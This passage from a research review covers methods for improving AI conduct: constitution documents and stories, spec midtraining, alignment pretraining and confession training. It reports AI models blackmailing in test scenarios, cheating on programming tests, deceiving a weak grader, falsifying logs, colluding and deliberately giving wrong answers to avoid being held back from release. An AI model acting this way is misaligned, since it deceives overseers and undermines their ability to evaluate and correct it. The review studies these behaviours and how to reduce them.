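Kutasov and colleagues also trained models on documents that discuss the constitution and on stories about AI characters who behave well. The stories narrate the characters' reasons and feelings as well as their actions. Many are about ordinary difficult conversations, and none was written with blackmail in mind. Training on both the documents and the stories lowered the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. In a smaller Claude model, the benefit of such documents lasted through later reinforcement learning on harmlessness.

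The model hadn't fully adopted the constitution as its own, though. It gave different answers when asked what Claude believes than when asked what it believes itself. Kutasov and colleagues also don't know which feature of the stories matters. They wrote many of the stories to show good mental health, such as setting boundaries and handling self-criticism, but any stories about kind and ethical AI might work just as well.

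Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026), in *Model Spec Midtraining*, studied how such documents affect what a model learns from later examples. A model spec is a document that describes how a model should behave, and midtraining is a stage between general pretraining and fine-tuning. In a simple demonstration, they fine-tuned two copies of Llama-3.1-8B on the same statements about cheese, such as a preference for cream cheese over Brie. They had first trained one copy on documents that attributed these preferences to a liking for affordable things, and the other on documents that attributed them to a liking for American things. After fine-tuning, the first copy preferred cheaper art and transport, while the second took more pro-American political positions.

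The method also worked on the blackmail tests and others like them. Li and colleagues wrote a spec that explained, for example, how fear of being shut down can distort judgment. Training on documents about this spec, and then on examples of good conduct in short chats, lowered misconduct from 68% to 5% in Qwen2.5-32B and from 54% to 7% in Qwen3-32B. Without the documents, training on examples that included the model's reasoning lowered it only to 48% and 14%, respectively. With enough examples, however, Qwen3-32B's misconduct fell to nearly zero with or without the documents.

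Their most useful experiment compared three specs with the same five rules. One stated only the rules, another explained the values behind them, and the third divided them into many more detailed rules and was as long as the second. All three led to the same amount of training text. Explanations and detailed rules both reduced misconduct compared with the bare rules. Explanations did better against one particular fault, in which a model reinterprets a safety rule to justify a harmful act:

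| Model | Bare rules | More detailed rules | Rules with explanations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B | 20% | 12% | 2% |
| Qwen3-32B | 6% | 2% | 0% |

This experiment is the best-controlled evidence that explaining the reasons for rules improves a model's conduct. Learning a rule's purpose presumably helps a model identify interpretations that would defeat it. However, the documents explained general rules, not what was wrong with a particular reply, so the experiment doesn't test critiques.

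### Stories about good and bad AI in pretraining

If models learn bad conduct from training text about AI, changing that text should change their conduct. Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Alignment Pretraining* by training 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch. They then gave the models questions that each describe a dilemma and offer two actions. In one question, an AI designing its successor can make the new system loyal to the developers' goals or secretly loyal to the designing AI's own goals.

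Tice and colleagues started with 2,671 questions drawn from articles about AI safety. For these questions, other models wrote documents, including news reports, research papers and film summaries, in which an AI faces a similar choice. In one set the AI chooses well, in the other it chooses badly, and both sets explain why it avoided the alternative. The researchers added one set or the other to the training data, where it made up about 1% of the text. They trained another model on data from which they had removed most discussion of AI.

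The table shows how often the models chose the bad action. No documents were written for the textbook questions. The last column shows results on the article questions after fine-tuning and DPO, with a prompt describing the model as helpful, honest and harmless.

| Pretraining data | Article questions | Textbook questions | Article questions, after later training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary text | 44.7% | 39.6% | 33.5% |
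| Most discussion of AI removed | 30.9% | 21.7% | 27.7% |
| Bad examples throughout | 50.8% | 40.1% | 20.9% |
| Bad examples at the end only | 73.5% | 67.9% | 42.6% |
| Good examples throughout | 9.2% | 5.9% | 9.3% |
| Good examples at the end only | 0.9% | 0.6% | 9.4% |

Good examples lowered the rate from 45% to 9% and helped just as much on the textbook questions, so the models hadn't just memorized the right choices. The improvement also lasted through later training. Good examples worked much better than removing discussion of AI, even though they often mention the bad option before the AI rejects it. Showing a model why an AI would reject bad conduct therefore seems more effective than keeping bad conduct out of its training data.

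The lasting effect of bad examples depended on when the model saw them. Examples added at the end of pretraining still raised misconduct after fine-tuning and DPO, but examples spread throughout pretraining led to less misconduct than ordinary text did. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure gives a model a clearer representation of bad conduct, which later training can suppress more easily. They trained only one model of each kind, so the difference may be partly due to chance.

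The questions are a weak test of conduct. Guessing would give the bad answer half the time, so the ordinary model's 45% rate of bad answers may reflect indecision more than a tendency to misbehave. The models also only had to choose a letter. All the good examples both show the better choice and give reasons for it, so the experiment can't separate their effects.

General stories about virtuous AI did much worse than these documents. In one collection of rewritten public-domain fiction, Huckleberry Finn has a cheerful and steadfast AI companion. Tice and colleagues point out that such stories are mostly plot and scenery, and that the AI rarely faces a serious dilemma. Kutasov and colleagues, by contrast, used stories that focused on how the AI made its decisions, and they used more capable models.

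Documents about good conduct may also fail to protect a model from what it learns later. A model that learns one narrow kind of misconduct, such as writing insecure code, can become misaligned much more widely, and Tice and colleagues' documents didn't prevent this. *Shallow Beliefs* (2026) found something similar with documents presenting reward hacking as compatible with good conduct. The model came to express that belief, but this didn't stop it from becoming more misaligned once it learned to reward hack. (Hu and colleagues' documents about reward hacking had mainly changed how often models did it.)

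### A larger model and more realistic tests

OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?*, published in March 2026, tested Tice and colleagues' documents on a model the size of o4-mini, one of the company's smaller reasoning models. After pretraining, one copy trained on about 340 million tokens of good examples, another on the same amount of bad examples, and a third on neither. All three then learned to reason through fine-tuning and reinforcement learning on mathematics, programming and similar tasks, with no safety training.

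On Tice and colleagues' own questions, the copies ranked as expected, with the one trained on good examples first and the one trained on bad examples last. The differences were smaller than in the original study, and even smaller on the textbook questions.

In chat tests of deception, harmful advice and compliance with OpenAI's rules, the copy trained on good examples and the copy trained on bad examples usually scored about the same. The first behaved better in a blackmail scenario, and the second did better in a test of concern for people's long-term well-being. Both did at least as well as the third copy on every chat test, so training on documents about the subject may have mattered more than whether the AI in them behaved well.

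The three copies' average scores on agent tests didn't differ significantly. These tests included opportunities to break rules secretly and programming problems a model could pass only by cheating. The copy trained on good examples did best on the tests of collusion between agents and of falsifying logs, but worst on a test of checking long documents.

One possible explanation is that OpenAI's models received no examples of good conduct after the documents. Li and colleagues' documents worked much better when such examples followed them. OpenAI left out safety training to isolate the effect of the documents. In this test, the documents didn't improve conduct by themselves, but OpenAI didn't test whether they would make later safety training more effective. The test also covered only one model, one collection of documents and one point in training. In later work, OpenAI reported broad improvements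 from reinforcement learning that directly rewarded beneficial traits.

### Training a model to report its own misconduct

A model can also learn to describe its own bad conduct afterwards. OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes a test of this method on a version of GPT-5 Thinking. After the model answers a request, the researchers prompt it for a report, which they call a confession. In the report, the model lists the instructions that its answer should have followed, assesses whether the answer followed each one and mentions any uncertainties.

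A separate reward model scores the report for honesty and completeness. This score doesn't change the reward for the answer, so a model that cheats on a programming test can be rewarded for passing the test and again for admitting that it cheated.

*Why We Are Excited About Confessions* (Barak, Wu and colleagues, 2026) explains why a model might be honest in the report even if it can deceive both graders. Suppose it has a 10% chance of solving a hard programming problem and a 50% chance of tricking either grader. On the problem itself, it earns more reward on average by cheating. But if an honest report convinces its grader more than half the time, the model earns more reward for the report by being honest than by lying. Admitting to cheating should be convincing because the model can point to the evidence.

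A test of this used a grader that was bad at counting words. One request asked for a letter in the voice of a famous chef, alternating between sentences of 12 and 18 words. The model wrote "(12)" or "(18)" after each sentence without getting the lengths right, then reported that it had not met the requirement. As training continued, the model became better at deceiving the grader in its answers, but its reports became more accurate until it admitted nearly all of its failures, even though the same weak grader scored the reports.

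Across tests meant to provoke misconduct, the model broke its instructions without reporting it 4.4% of the time. OpenAI describes this as a share of all answers, so the share of misconduct that went unreported must be higher. For example, if the model had broken its instructions in 20% of its answers, it would have failed to report 22% of those cases.

Barak and colleagues also compared reports before and after a newer round of training. When the model had broken an instruction, training made it more likely to say so clearly, where it might previously have said it was unsure. This may show more thoroughness rather than more honesty, especially as OpenAI attributes almost all of the missed cases to confusion. Reports seemed to get worse in one test, where the model had deliberately given wrong answers because a high score would have prevented its release. It often admitted that the answers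 were wrong without saying why it had given them.

The training teaches a model to identify bad conduct and explain which instruction it broke, but doesn't show the model what it should have done instead. OpenAI states that confessions reveal bad behavior but do not prevent it, and the chef's letter is a clear example. The model learned to describe its cheating accurately but kept cheating because cheating still earned a reward.

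A simpler method trains models to admit factual mistakes in short conversations. Models trained this way also became more honest in unrelated situations, for instance by revealing hidden objectives when questioned. *Off policy honesty training generalizes better than on* found that the training worked better when the mistakes came from an outside source than from the model itself, but found little evidence to explain why.

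Developers could try to improve a model's conduct by penalizing whatever it confesses to. The Center for AI Safety's *Training LLMs for Honesty via Confessions* warns that this could make confessions less effective. A model can avoid the penalty either by behaving better or by no longer confessing.
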